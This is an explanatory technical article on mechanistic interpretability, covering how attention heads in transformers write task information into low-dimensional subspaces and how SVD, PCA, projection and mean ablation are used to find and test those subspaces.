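# Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Transformer Weights That Carry Out Algorithmic Tasks

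## What it means for a few directions to carry out a task

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process sequences of text fragments called tokens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network compute. They have repeatedly found that a specific task can depend on a very small part of the network. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 infers a constant from examples and adds it to a new number. They traced most of this ability to three small components, each of which encodes the constant in six dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space. Interpreting such a result correctly requires some linear algebra and an understanding of how a transformer moves information between tokens.

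### How information moves through a transformer

The model first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts it into a score for each possible next token.

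The first of a layer's two parts is attention, which consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to and adds the result to the residual stream of the current token. The head's query and key matrices determine the weights in that average. Its value matrix $W_V$ extracts a short value vector from each token, and its output projection $W_O$ maps the averaged value vector back to the full width $d$. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV matrix, is the complete linear map from a token the head reads to what it writes.

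A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the MLP multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It moves no information between tokens, but the zeroing step lets it compute functions that no single matrix can.

### Rank, projection and two decompositions

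A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by adding multiples of some chosen directions. One direction gives a line through zero, two independent directions give a plane, and the number of independent directions is the dimension. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace formed by all its possible outputs.

Orthogonal projection splits a vector $h$ into a part inside a subspace and a part at right angles to it. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, then the projection matrix is $P = QQ^\top$. The part inside the subspace is $Ph$, and the remainder is $h - Ph$.

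The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each piece detects one input direction $v_i$, writes along one output direction $u_i$, and stretches by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A two-by-two case comes out in whole numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

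The first piece has singular value √40, about 6.32. It responds to inputs along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 2). The second has singular value √10, about 3.16, responds to inputs along (1, −1) and writes along (2, −1). Truncating the matrix to rank 1 keeps only the larger piece, which accounts for 40 of the 50 in the sum of squared entries, or 80%. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to the original.

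Whether 80% is good enough depends on the input. For the input (1, 1), the full and truncated matrices both give (4, 8). For (1, −1), the full matrix gives (4, −2), but the truncated one gives (0, 0).

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same decomposition to recordings instead of weights. A researcher records a head's output on many inputs, subtracts the average, and runs an SVD on the table of recordings. The principal components are the directions along which the recordings vary most. PCA and the SVD of the weights can rank the same directions in opposite order. Suppose the inputs to the matrix above vary independently along (1, −1) and (1, 1), with ten times as much spread along (1, −1). The outputs then spread about 31.6 units along (2, −1) and 6.3 along (1, 2), so the first principal component is the direction that the SVD of the weights ranks last. Friedman, Lampinen and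 colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, stress that the components describe the model together with one collection of inputs, and that another collection may yield different components.

### Algorithmic tasks

A task is algorithmic when a known rule determines the one right answer to every question. The standard example is modular addition, a + b mod p, which gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, the answer to 5 + 4 is 2. *Grokking* (2022) compares training on a table of these sums to solving a Sudoku, since the network sees part of the table and has to fill in the blanks. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, with no arithmetic built in. Small transformers learn the task by a method based on rotations around a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out this method in full in *Progress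 measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

Such tasks suit experiments that remove parts of a network. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that an algorithmic dataset is a finite and complete set of input-output pairs, whereas ordinary training data is a sample from an unknown distribution. For p = 53, a researcher can test the network on all 2,809 questions. Random guessing scores just under 2%, which gives a clear baseline for failure.

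Errors are also informative, because a wrong answer differs from the right one in a specific way. A model that answers 48 where the sum is 38 has the units digit right and the tens digit wrong. In the task that Hu and colleagues studied, a prompt might pair 4 with 9 and 20 with 25, then give 31 alone, so that the model has to infer the hidden constant, 5, and add it. They found that four of a head's six dimensions track the constant's units digit and two track its tens digit. From this, one can predict which digit should go wrong when a given dimension is removed. Ordinary text prediction offers no comparable check, since many next words are acceptable and a lower score could have almost any cause.

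### A head is narrow by design

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of width 768 and attention heads of size 64. In each head, $W_V$ maps 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ maps those 64 back to 768. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) explains that the head's OV matrix is therefore 768 by 768 but has at most 64 nonzero singular values. For every input, the head writes into the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the stream's width.

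This limit comes from a convention in the original transformer, which set the head size to the model's width divided by the number of heads (512/8 = 64). *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) argued that this convention makes heads less expressive, and proposed choosing the head size independently of the number of heads. A head's subspace is a finding only if it has fewer dimensions than the head size, so it isn't one that a GPT-2 head writes into 64 dimensions. The six dimensions in Llama 3 are a finding because a head in that model has 128.

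A whole attention layer doesn't have this restriction. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, each of which can write to 64 dimensions, so together they could cover all 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Low-dimensional" can mean that a weight matrix has low rank, that the vectors a head actually writes occupy few dimensions, or that a few dimensions are enough for the model to get a task's answers right. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

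*Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the weight matrices of ordinary language models mostly have high rank, so truncating them directly causes large errors, while the activations are clearly low-rank. *Lillama* (2024) confirmed this pattern with its own measurements, whereas *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) only cites earlier work for it. These comparisons concern whole layers, which have no 64-dimensional bottleneck to force low rank.

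*LimiX-2M* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, derives how a head's activity can be low-dimensional whatever the rank of its weights. Suppose every token the head reads has the form $x_i = c + \alpha_i f + \eta_i g$, where the vectors $c$, $f$ and $g$ are fixed and only the coefficients $\alpha_i$ and $\eta_i$ vary. The value vectors are then $W_V c + \alpha_i W_V f + \eta_i W_V g$. Attention weights add up to 1, so averaging the value vectors leaves $W_V c$ unchanged and averages the two coefficients. $W_O$ is linear and keeps this form. Because the inputs vary along only two directions, the head's outputs lie on a plane, a line or a point, even if $W_V$ and $W_O$ have the highest rank their shapes permit.

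Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of attention outputs in real language models, using whole layers with all heads summed and 10 million vectors per measurement. Effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals the number of singular values when they are all equal, and falls as a few become much larger than the rest. The small matrix above, with singular values 6.32 and 3.16, has an effective rank of 1.89. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the full width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to $W_O$, which further compresses the combined output of the heads.

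In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, putting back 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions, about 1,600 of 4,096, restored over 99% of the next-token prediction performance lost when the output was deleted. This test measured performance on general text, so the total includes dimensions that serve any purpose. A claim that one task uses far fewer dimensions would not contradict this result, because the remaining dimensions may serve everything else the model does.

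A small task subspace also doesn't have to lie where the weights or the activity are strongest. In the two-by-two example, the matrix has full rank and its outputs can spread over both dimensions. If the later layers solve some task using only the component along (2, −1), one dimension is enough for that task, and truncating the weights to rank 1 would remove that dimension.

None of the three claims explains how the model computes its answer. A GPT-2 head with random weights has an OV matrix of rank 64, even though it has learned nothing. A head that always attends to the same first token writes nearly the same vector every time, so its activity is as low-dimensional as possible, but that vector contains no information about the rest of the prompt.

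A small subspace can preserve a model's correct answers without revealing how the model computes them. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types. They then projected the second layer's keys and queries, which determine where a head attends but not what it writes, onto a few singular directions. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On unseen patterns, the original still performed nearly perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Someone who inferred the algorithm from those four dimensions would therefore have wrongly predicted the original model's behaviour on unseen patterns.

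*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied attention heads that help Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind, pick the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. The heads' queries and keys fit into three dimensions with no loss of performance, but varying the prompts only partly explained what those dimensions encode. They seem to represent something like "Nth item in a list", mixed with a less general feature tied to the particular labels. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found compact task subspaces, and it states explicitly that its results do not imply recovery of the full circuit.

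### Sufficient and necessary

Testing whether a subspace carries out a task requires an intervention on the model. The subspace is sufficient if the model can still do the task when only that subspace is kept, and necessary if the model fails when only that subspace is removed. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) states both conditions with the projection $P$: performance should hold up when $Ph$ replaces the activation $h$, and should drop to near chance when $h - Ph$ replaces it. Here $h$ is measured from its average over many inputs, so removing a subspace means fixing that part of the activation at its average, which is called mean ablation. Setting it to zero instead could disturb later layers that rely on the average, and the model might then fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

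A subspace can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, or the reverse. If a model stores the same number in two separate places, either copy is sufficient, so the model doesn't need both. If one dimension holds the tens digit of an answer and another holds the units digit, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Duplicate copies occur in practice. Schiffman trained transformers on addition mod 53 and kept training them long after they had mastered it. He projected a layer's whole hidden state rather than the output of single heads. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same during the extra training, while the number he had to remove to bring accuracy down to chance grew dramatically.

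Standards also differ on how large a drop in accuracy counts as failure. Hu and colleagues tested their three heads as whole units. To test sufficiency, they added the heads' average output for each constant to prompts that contained no examples, with 30 other heads contributing only their overall averages, and the model reached 79% accuracy. To test necessity, they mean-ablated the three heads in ordinary prompts with examples, and accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The heads clearly matter, but 43% is far above chance, so something else in the model still does part of the task. By Schiffman's stricter standard, the three heads would not count as necessary.

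Researchers usually start with the weights of the attention heads, because $W_O$ determines where each head can write. They find candidate directions in that space from an SVD of the weights, or from recorded activity combined with its effect on the output. They then keep only k dimensions (the retained rank), measure accuracy and errors, and repeat for many values of k, which is called a rank sweep. This is easiest in small transformers trained on modular addition and harder in language models that add numbers. A sweep needs a matched-rank control, which is the same intervention on a different subspace with the same number of dimensions, because deleting almost anything from a network does some damage. A subspace that passes this test may still only hold an answer that an earlier layer computed, and further experiments are needed to tell whether the subspace helps compute the answer.

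## How an attention head writes values into a subspace

Let $x_t$ be the vector that a head reads at token $t$, which in most models is the residual stream after a normalisation step, and let $a_t$ be the attention weight on that token. The head output is $W_O$ times the weighted average of the value vectors $W_V x_t$:

$$h = W_O \sum_t a_t W_V x_t$$

Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying $W_O$ to every value vector before averaging gives the same result:

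$$h = \sum_t a_t \, W_O W_V x_t$$

Models average the value vectors before applying $W_O$, because multiplying one vector takes less computation than multiplying one per token. McCormick (2025) considers the head easier to understand if we apply $W_O$ before the attention weights. Each token then has its own full-width vector, $W_O W_V x_t$, and the attention weights only set how much of it goes into the sum.

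Software usually hides this structure. It stacks the averaged value vectors of all the heads, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. The large matrix consists of the heads' own output projections side by side, so with two heads the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^{(1)} & W_O^{(2)} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = W_O^{(1)} z_1 + W_O^{(2)} z_2$$

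The layer's output is the sum of separate head outputs, and a researcher can change one block of the matrix without changing the other heads' outputs.

### Projecting the output of one head

Let $P = UU^\top$ be the orthogonal projection onto a candidate subspace of the residual stream. Applying it to the head output gives

$$Ph = \sum_t a_t \, P W_O W_V x_t$$

This splits the projected output into one contribution per source token, and the contributions sum exactly to that output. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on token A and 10% on token B, with $W_O W_V x_A = (0, 5)$ and $W_O W_V x_B = (10, 0)$. The head output is (1, 4.5). If the candidate subspace is the first coordinate, the projected output is (1, 0), and all of it comes from token B. Someone looking only at the attention weights would have picked token A. For this reason, Hu and colleagues separate the two factors, calling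 $P W_O W_V x_t$ the extracted information and $a_t$ the aggregation weight. They use the split to trace the added constant back through a Llama 3 prompt.

Deleting a token does more than remove its contribution from the output. It also raises the attention weights on the other tokens, because the weights must add up to 1. The split also doesn't show where the information originally came from. Earlier layers move information between tokens, so by the middle of the network $x_t$ can hold information about words that came before $t$.

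A researcher can also apply the projection by replacing $W_O$ with $P W_O$ and running the model normally, since $P(W_O z) = (P W_O) z$ for every averaged value vector $z$. Replacing $W_O$ with $W_O - P W_O$ instead removes the part of the head's output in the subspace and keeps the rest. Neither edit affects where the head attends, because its attention weights depend on the query and key matrices. A rank sweep over one head is therefore a series of models that differ only in one block of one matrix. The edit applies at every token position, so a researcher who wants to change only the last token has to project the activation while the model runs.

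Editing $W_O$ is safer than editing $W_V$ for two reasons. First, some models, including GPT-2, add a constant vector $b_V$ to every value vector. Salfati (2026), in *Attention-Weighted Value Projection for KV-Cache Compression*, points out that projecting only $W_V$ leaves this constant unprojected, so part of the head's output can still lie outside the intended subspace. Replacing $W_O$ with $P W_O$ projects the constant too. Second, in models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, several heads share one value matrix, so editing $W_V$ would change all of them. Each head has its own block of $W_O$, which can be edited separately.

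### The average and the rescaling

The projection so far sets everything outside the subspace to zero. Mean ablation instead fixes it at its average $\mu$:

$$\mu + P(h - \mu) = Ph + (I - P)\mu$$

The extra term $(I - P)\mu$ is the same for every input, so the intervention is still a weight edit, with a constant vector added to the head's output. This vector gives later layers no information about the particular prompt.

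Leaving out the constant can still break the model. Suppose a head writes (100, 1) when the answer is even and (100, −1) when it is odd. Only the second coordinate distinguishes the two cases, but keeping it and zeroing the first gives later layers (0, 1) or (0, −1), which are unlike anything they received in training. If the model then fails, one dimension may wrongly seem insufficient. Setting the first coordinate to its average of 100 instead of zero restores the head's original output. Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the heads in their addition task mainly supply a constant signal, such as that the output should be a number, and they kept those heads at their average outputs.

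An average over addition prompts preserves whatever all addition prompts have in common. The test would be stricter with an average over general text, which would remove what those prompts share.

Normalisation adds a complication that no constant can fix. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each later component receives it. Llama models use the root mean square of the entries. For a stream of (3, 4) this is about 3.54, so the next layer receives (0.85, 1.13). If an intervention removes the second coordinate, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the next layer receives (1.41, 0). The first coordinate has grown by two thirds, although the intervention removed only the second.

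*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by removing a head in the last attention layer. The attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel in this model, so removing the head did not change the MLP's input, and only the final normalisation could compensate. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes increased the logit difference, the gap in score between two candidate answers, even though the head's direct effect on it was positive, because the remaining components then counted for more. A small drop in accuracy after a projection is therefore weak evidence that the removed dimensions did nothing.

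### Cutting one head or the whole stream

Many studies project the residual stream instead of a head's output. The stream is a sum, so the projection applies to each of its terms:

$$P\Big(e + \sum_i h_i + \sum_j m_j\Big) = Pe + \sum_i P h_i + \sum_j P m_j$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, and $h_i$ and $m_j$ are the outputs of the earlier heads and MLPs. Keeping only the component in the subspace now discards parts of every term, whereas projecting one head's output leaves the other terms intact.

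In the addition task, the claim that six dimensions are sufficient is much stronger for the whole residual stream than for one head's output. To add a hidden constant to the query number 31, a model needs both numbers. A six-dimensional subspace of a head's output has to carry only the constant, because the query number can reach later layers by other routes. Six dimensions of the whole stream would have to carry the constant, the query number and everything else that later layers need at that token.

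Removing a subspace from the residual stream also deletes more than removing it from one head's output. If two heads write the constant in the same direction, removing that direction from one head leaves the other head's copy in place, while removing it from the stream after both heads deletes both copies. If the model fails after the stream projection, this shows that later layers need something in that direction, but it doesn't show which component wrote it.

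Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, use the whole-layer cut to study logical inference in Gemma and Qwen language models. They search for the lowest-rank subspace of a layer's activations that preserves performance when they remove everything outside it. Keeping only the subspaces they found in late layers preserved logical inference but damaged factual knowledge, working memory, cognitive control and arithmetic. This damage is to be expected, since the cut also discards the contributions of components used for other tasks. Removing the same subspaces reduced logical inference to chance and largely spared the other abilities.

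In very small models, the whole-stream cut can leave very few dimensions. Schiffman trained three single-layer transformers on sequences from a four-state Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. In each model, three dimensions of the 64-dimensional hidden state were sufficient and necessary for the task. Three are enough because there are only four sets of probabilities to represent, and four points measured from their average span at most three dimensions.

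### Averaging can erase the largest direction

Both kinds of cut need a subspace to keep, and the directions in which a head's value vectors are largest can be the wrong choice. Salfati shows this for the KV cache, where a language model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens while it generates text. One way to shrink the cache is to store fewer dimensions of each value vector. The model uses only weighted averages of these vectors, so the subspace should preserve those averages.

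Let $V$ be a table with one value vector per row, and $\alpha$ a table of attention weights with one row for each token that the head updates. The averages are then the rows of $\alpha V$. Salfati proves that, with the attention weights held fixed, the best subspace of $r$ dimensions consists of the leading eigenvectors of

$$M = V^\top \alpha^\top \alpha V$$

and that the squared error is exactly the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. This amounts to PCA on the averages without subtracting their mean. The proof is short. The squared error equals the total squared length of the averages minus the part inside the subspace, so the best subspace is the one that holds as much of that length as possible.

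In Salfati's example, two tokens have the value vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the head attends equally to both when updating each token, so both averages are (0, 1). The value vectors have a total squared length of 18 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second, so PCA on the values keeps only the first. Because that coordinate cancels in the average, the head's entire output is lost. PCA on the averages keeps the second coordinate, which preserves the full output.

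The example works only if the mean isn't restored. The value vectors average (0, 1), so keeping the first coordinate and adding back the mean would recover them perfectly. Adding a second prompt with value vectors (3, −1) and (−3, −1) makes the mean over both prompts zero, so restoring it no longer helps. The head outputs (0, 1) for the first prompt and (0, −1) for the second. The first coordinate is still the top principal component of the values, but keeping only that coordinate would erase the only difference between the prompts. Salfati's example is constructed, uses bidirectional attention, and doesn't estimate how often real heads behave this way.

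Working with the averages still ignores the output projection $W_O$. In Salfati's example, the averages are (10, 0) and (0, 1), and $W_O$ multiplies the first coordinate by 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. Before the projection, the first coordinate is the better one to keep. After it, the outputs are (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), so keeping only the first coordinate gives a squared error of 1, while keeping only the second gives 0.0001.

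| Where one looks for the largest direction | Salfati's case | Coordinate kept | Squared error in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | (3, 1), (−3, 1) | First | 2, the entire averaged output |
| Averaged value vectors | (0, 1), (0, 1) | Second | 0 |
| Averages before $W_O$ | (10, 0), (0, 1) | First | 1 after $W_O$ |
| Outputs after $W_O$ | (0.01, 0), (0, 1) | Second | 0.0001 |

This is a reason to study what a head writes by measuring $h$ itself, after both the averaging and the output projection. The singular directions of $W_O$ come from the weights alone, so they don't account for the averaging. Even in $h$, a component's size is an imperfect guide to how much later layers use it. Salfati's theorem guarantees the smallest error in the averages and nothing about the model's predictions.

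### How many dimensions attention outputs fill

In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that 99% of the variance in a layer's attention output can be captured with a number of principal components equal to about 60% of the full width. The effective rank is also about 60% of the full width. They later retitled the paper *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* for ICML 2026.

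Their main experiments used GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The text came mostly from SlimPajama, an English collection of web pages, code and scientific papers, with a Chinese collection called CCI3-Data as a further check. Sampling error was negligible. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens from one Llama layer gave an average effective rank of 2,523 out of 4,096, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Effective rank rose somewhat with depth, from 2,351 at layer 7 to 2,506 at layer 15 and 2,654 at layer 23.

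The results also vary between models. The table gives the effective rank in each model's middle layer, with its share of the full width in brackets.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
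| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code only | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but in two of the Qwen3 rows the residual stream has a lower effective rank than either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream can be low-rank on narrow datasets. This could explain the result on code, but not the result for Qwen3-4B, which they tested on the broad English collection. So the claim that attention outputs are always the most compressed is too strong, although the 60% figure is a fair summary for most of these models.

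The outputs of a layer's attention heads don't fill the whole residual stream, even though the heads together have enough dimensions to do so. This can happen when the subspaces they write into overlap. For example, two heads that each write into a plane can together fill four dimensions, but only three if the planes share a line. Wang and colleagues attribute the low dimension to this kind of overlap in the ICML version of their paper.

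The 2025 version supports the explanation by separating two influences on the variance in each output direction: how much the stacked value averages vary, and how strongly $W_O$ stretches or shrinks that variation. In the directions with the most variance, the output closely follows the variation in the averages. In the weakest directions, $W_O$ causes most of the decline. This fits with overlapping heads, since blocks that write in similar directions make the combined matrix strong in those directions and weak in others. The overlap is usually partial, so the weak directions still carry a little variance, and the 60% figure depends on the chosen cutoff.

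Sixty per cent of 4,096 dimensions is about 2,500, roughly 400 times the six that Hu and colleagues report for a head in the addition task. Part of the difference comes from what each team measured. Wang and colleagues combined all 32 heads of a layer and recorded their output on millions of tokens of varied text. Hu and colleagues took single heads and averaged each one's output over 100 prompts for each of 30 constants, which removes most of the variation unrelated to the constant. Thirty averages, measured from their common mean, can span at most 29 dimensions. It is still informative that six dimensions hold 97% of the variance, but those six should be compared with 29 possible dimensions rather than 4,096.

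The rest of the gap arises because general text requires many more dimensions. In the Llama layer that Wang and colleagues tested, a quarter of the dimensions, about 1,000, recovered 95% of the prediction performance lost when they set the attention output to zero. Individual heads also need many dimensions for general text. Salfati lists older measurements for Mistral 7B, whose heads have 128 dimensions. Projecting the value weights to rank 64 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.19 to 13.07, and projecting them to rank 32 raised it to 44.19. Salfati presents these as historical records and has not reproduced them, but the increases are far too large for rounding differences to explain.

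If each task takes six dimensions, a layer that uses 2,500 would have room for about 400 tasks without overlap, and real tasks can share both directions and heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on sequences driven by several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. The task constrains only the sum of what the heads write for each factor, so separate factors did not need separate heads. One head's small subspace may therefore be part of a computation spread over several heads, and the same head may write into other subspaces for other purposes.

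*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) compared the demands of different tasks more directly, using hidden activations rather than the outputs of single heads. It tested fully trained transformers against ones whose internal weights stayed at their random starting values, so that training could change only the embeddings. On algorithmic tasks, both kinds worked in low-dimensional subspaces that were sufficient for the task. On language modelling and memorisation, the random transformers concentrated their activity in fewer dimensions than the fully trained ones and performed worse. The random transformers also did much worse on a task designed to require many dimensions.

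## Finding the directions in the weights

A researcher can find candidate directions without running the model by taking an SVD of a head's weights. The result depends on which matrix they decompose. With $W_O$, the most obvious choice, the ranking of the directions can differ between models that behave identically.

### Which matrix to decompose

For one head of GPT-2 Small, the SVD of $W_O$ gives 64 output directions, ranked by how strongly $W_O$ stretches an averaged value vector along each. The ranking does not depend on $W_V$, so a direction can rank first even if the value vectors hardly vary along the matching input direction.

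One can also decompose the layer's full output matrix, which combines all 12 heads. Its output directions are the eigenvectors of

$$\sum_i W_O^{(i)} W_O^{(i)\top}$$

so a direction ranks high if one head writes along it strongly or if several heads share it. This suits questions about the layer's total output. It is a poor way to find a task that depends on one head, because a direction that only one head uses can rank below many shared ones. The matching input directions also mix the value vectors of different heads, so a single piece of this SVD no longer belongs to any one of them.

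Each component of the OV matrix's SVD pairs a direction the head reads from the residual stream with the direction along which it writes the result.

The OV matrix is also the only one of these that the head's function fixes. Take any invertible matrix $A$ of the head's size, and replace $W_O$ with $W_O A^{-1}$, $W_V$ with $A W_V$ and the value bias, if there is one, with $A b_V$. The two changes cancel in the product, so the head gives the same output as before on every input. A two-dimensional head shows what this does to the ranking:

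$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Both products give the OV matrix diag(3, 6), whose top direction is the second coordinate. In the first product, $W_O$ is diag(3, 1), so truncating it to rank 1 keeps only the first coordinate. In the second, $W_O$ is diag(1, 6), so the same truncation keeps only the second coordinate. A rank sweep over the singular directions of $W_O$ could therefore give different curves for two models that compute the same function.

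The whole-layer matrix has the same problem. Multiplying one head's $W_O$ by 10 and dividing its $W_V$ by 10 doesn't change the model's behavior, but it moves that head's directions up the layer's ranking. Placing the OV matrices side by side instead avoids this.

Rescaling can't change the set of directions that $W_O$ spans, so the 64-dimensional subspace a head writes into is well defined, and only the order of directions within it is arbitrary. Training may make the order less arbitrary, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the split with the smallest sum of squared entries, which here is diag(√3, √6) for both matrices. With this split, $W_O$ and the OV matrix have the same output directions in the same order. But a trained model may not reach it, so it is safer to decompose the product, which takes little compute.

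The singular directions of the OV matrix can still be unstable. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.01&0\\0&2.99\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&0.01\\0.01&3\end{pmatrix}$$

When several singular values of a weight matrix are close together, the subspace spanned by their singular directions is reliable, but the individual directions may not be, because a small change to the matrix can rotate them within that subspace. For example, the matrices [[3.01, 0], [0, 2.99]] and [[3, 0.01], [0.01, 3]] both have singular values 3.01 and 2.99, and no entry differs by more than 0.01. Yet the singular directions of the first lie along the two axes, while those of the second lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are rotated 45 degrees from the axes.

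### Ranking directions by what later heads read

Singular values measure how strongly a head writes, but a task depends on what later components do with the result. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues ranked the directions of GPT-2 Small's heads by how later components use them. The studies of singular directions described below build on their work.

Earlier researchers had already identified the important heads for the chosen task. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. A duplicate-token head detects that John occurs twice, and four inhibition heads pass that signal to a later mover head, where it reduces attention to John. The mover head copies whatever it attends to, so the model answers Mary. Heads are labeled by layer and then by head number, so the mover head, 9.9, is head 9 in layer 9. The pieces of a head's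 SVD get a third number, counted from zero, so 8.6.2 is the piece of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value.

To measure how well an earlier head's OV matrix $M$ connects to a matrix $N$ through which a later head reads, they started from the composition score of Elhage and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{CS}(M,N) = \frac{\lVert NM \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert \, \lVert N \rVert}$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $N$ is the later head's OV matrix when that head reads through its values, and the product of its query and key matrices when it reads through its queries or keys. The score was mostly noise when applied to whole heads, and pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

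The scores became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues applied them to one rank-1 piece at a time. For a piece $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ the formula reduces to

$$c_i = \frac{\lVert N u_i \rVert}{\lVert N \rVert}$$

The singular value cancels, so the score depends only on how strongly the later head reads the direction $u_i$. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the $c_i^2$, weighted by $\sigma_i^2$, which can hide a single strong connection. Suppose a head has 64 pieces with equal singular values, of which 63 score 0.05 and one scores 0.5. The whole head then scores 0.08, compared with 0.05 without the strong piece.

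In GPT-2 Small, piece 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head when paired with the mover head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each, and the duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads through two pieces. Starting from a single inhibition piece, researchers could use the scores to find many of the other heads in the circuit without running the model.

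Merullo and colleagues then tested the pieces by editing the weights. They set one singular value of an OV matrix to zero, split the result evenly between $W_O$ and $W_V$, and ran the model. They measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-connected piece of one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, although doing so in head 7.3 alone had little effect. These drops are substantial for removing one dimension out of 64 while the other three inhibition heads remained intact.

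A test of sufficiency kept only one piece of each inhibition head. The average inhibition score was 0.7 in the intact model. It fell to 0.3, less than half the original, when each head kept its best-connected piece, and to 0.04 when each kept the piece with its largest singular value. The best-connected pieces of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 rank seventh, third and second by singular value, so a rank sweep that adds directions in order of singular value would need seven dimensions of head 7.9 to reach the one that matters most.

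A high composition score doesn't show that a piece matters to a particular task. The strongest connection from any head to mover head 9.9 comes from piece 8.3.0, but deleting that piece lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to do something else. It puts about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun if that noun suits the current verb, as "book" suits "reading", and about 5% if it doesn't. The weights can show that two heads are connected, but finding out when the connection is used requires running the model.

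### Three dimensions for a place in a list

A rank-1 piece can write only along a line, so its signal is easy to vary. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of an inhibition head with a chosen multiple of its best direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head attended less to the first name in the sentence or to the second. The direction encodes a name's position rather than the name itself. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect. A further experiment checked for the subspace illusion, in which an intervention works by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

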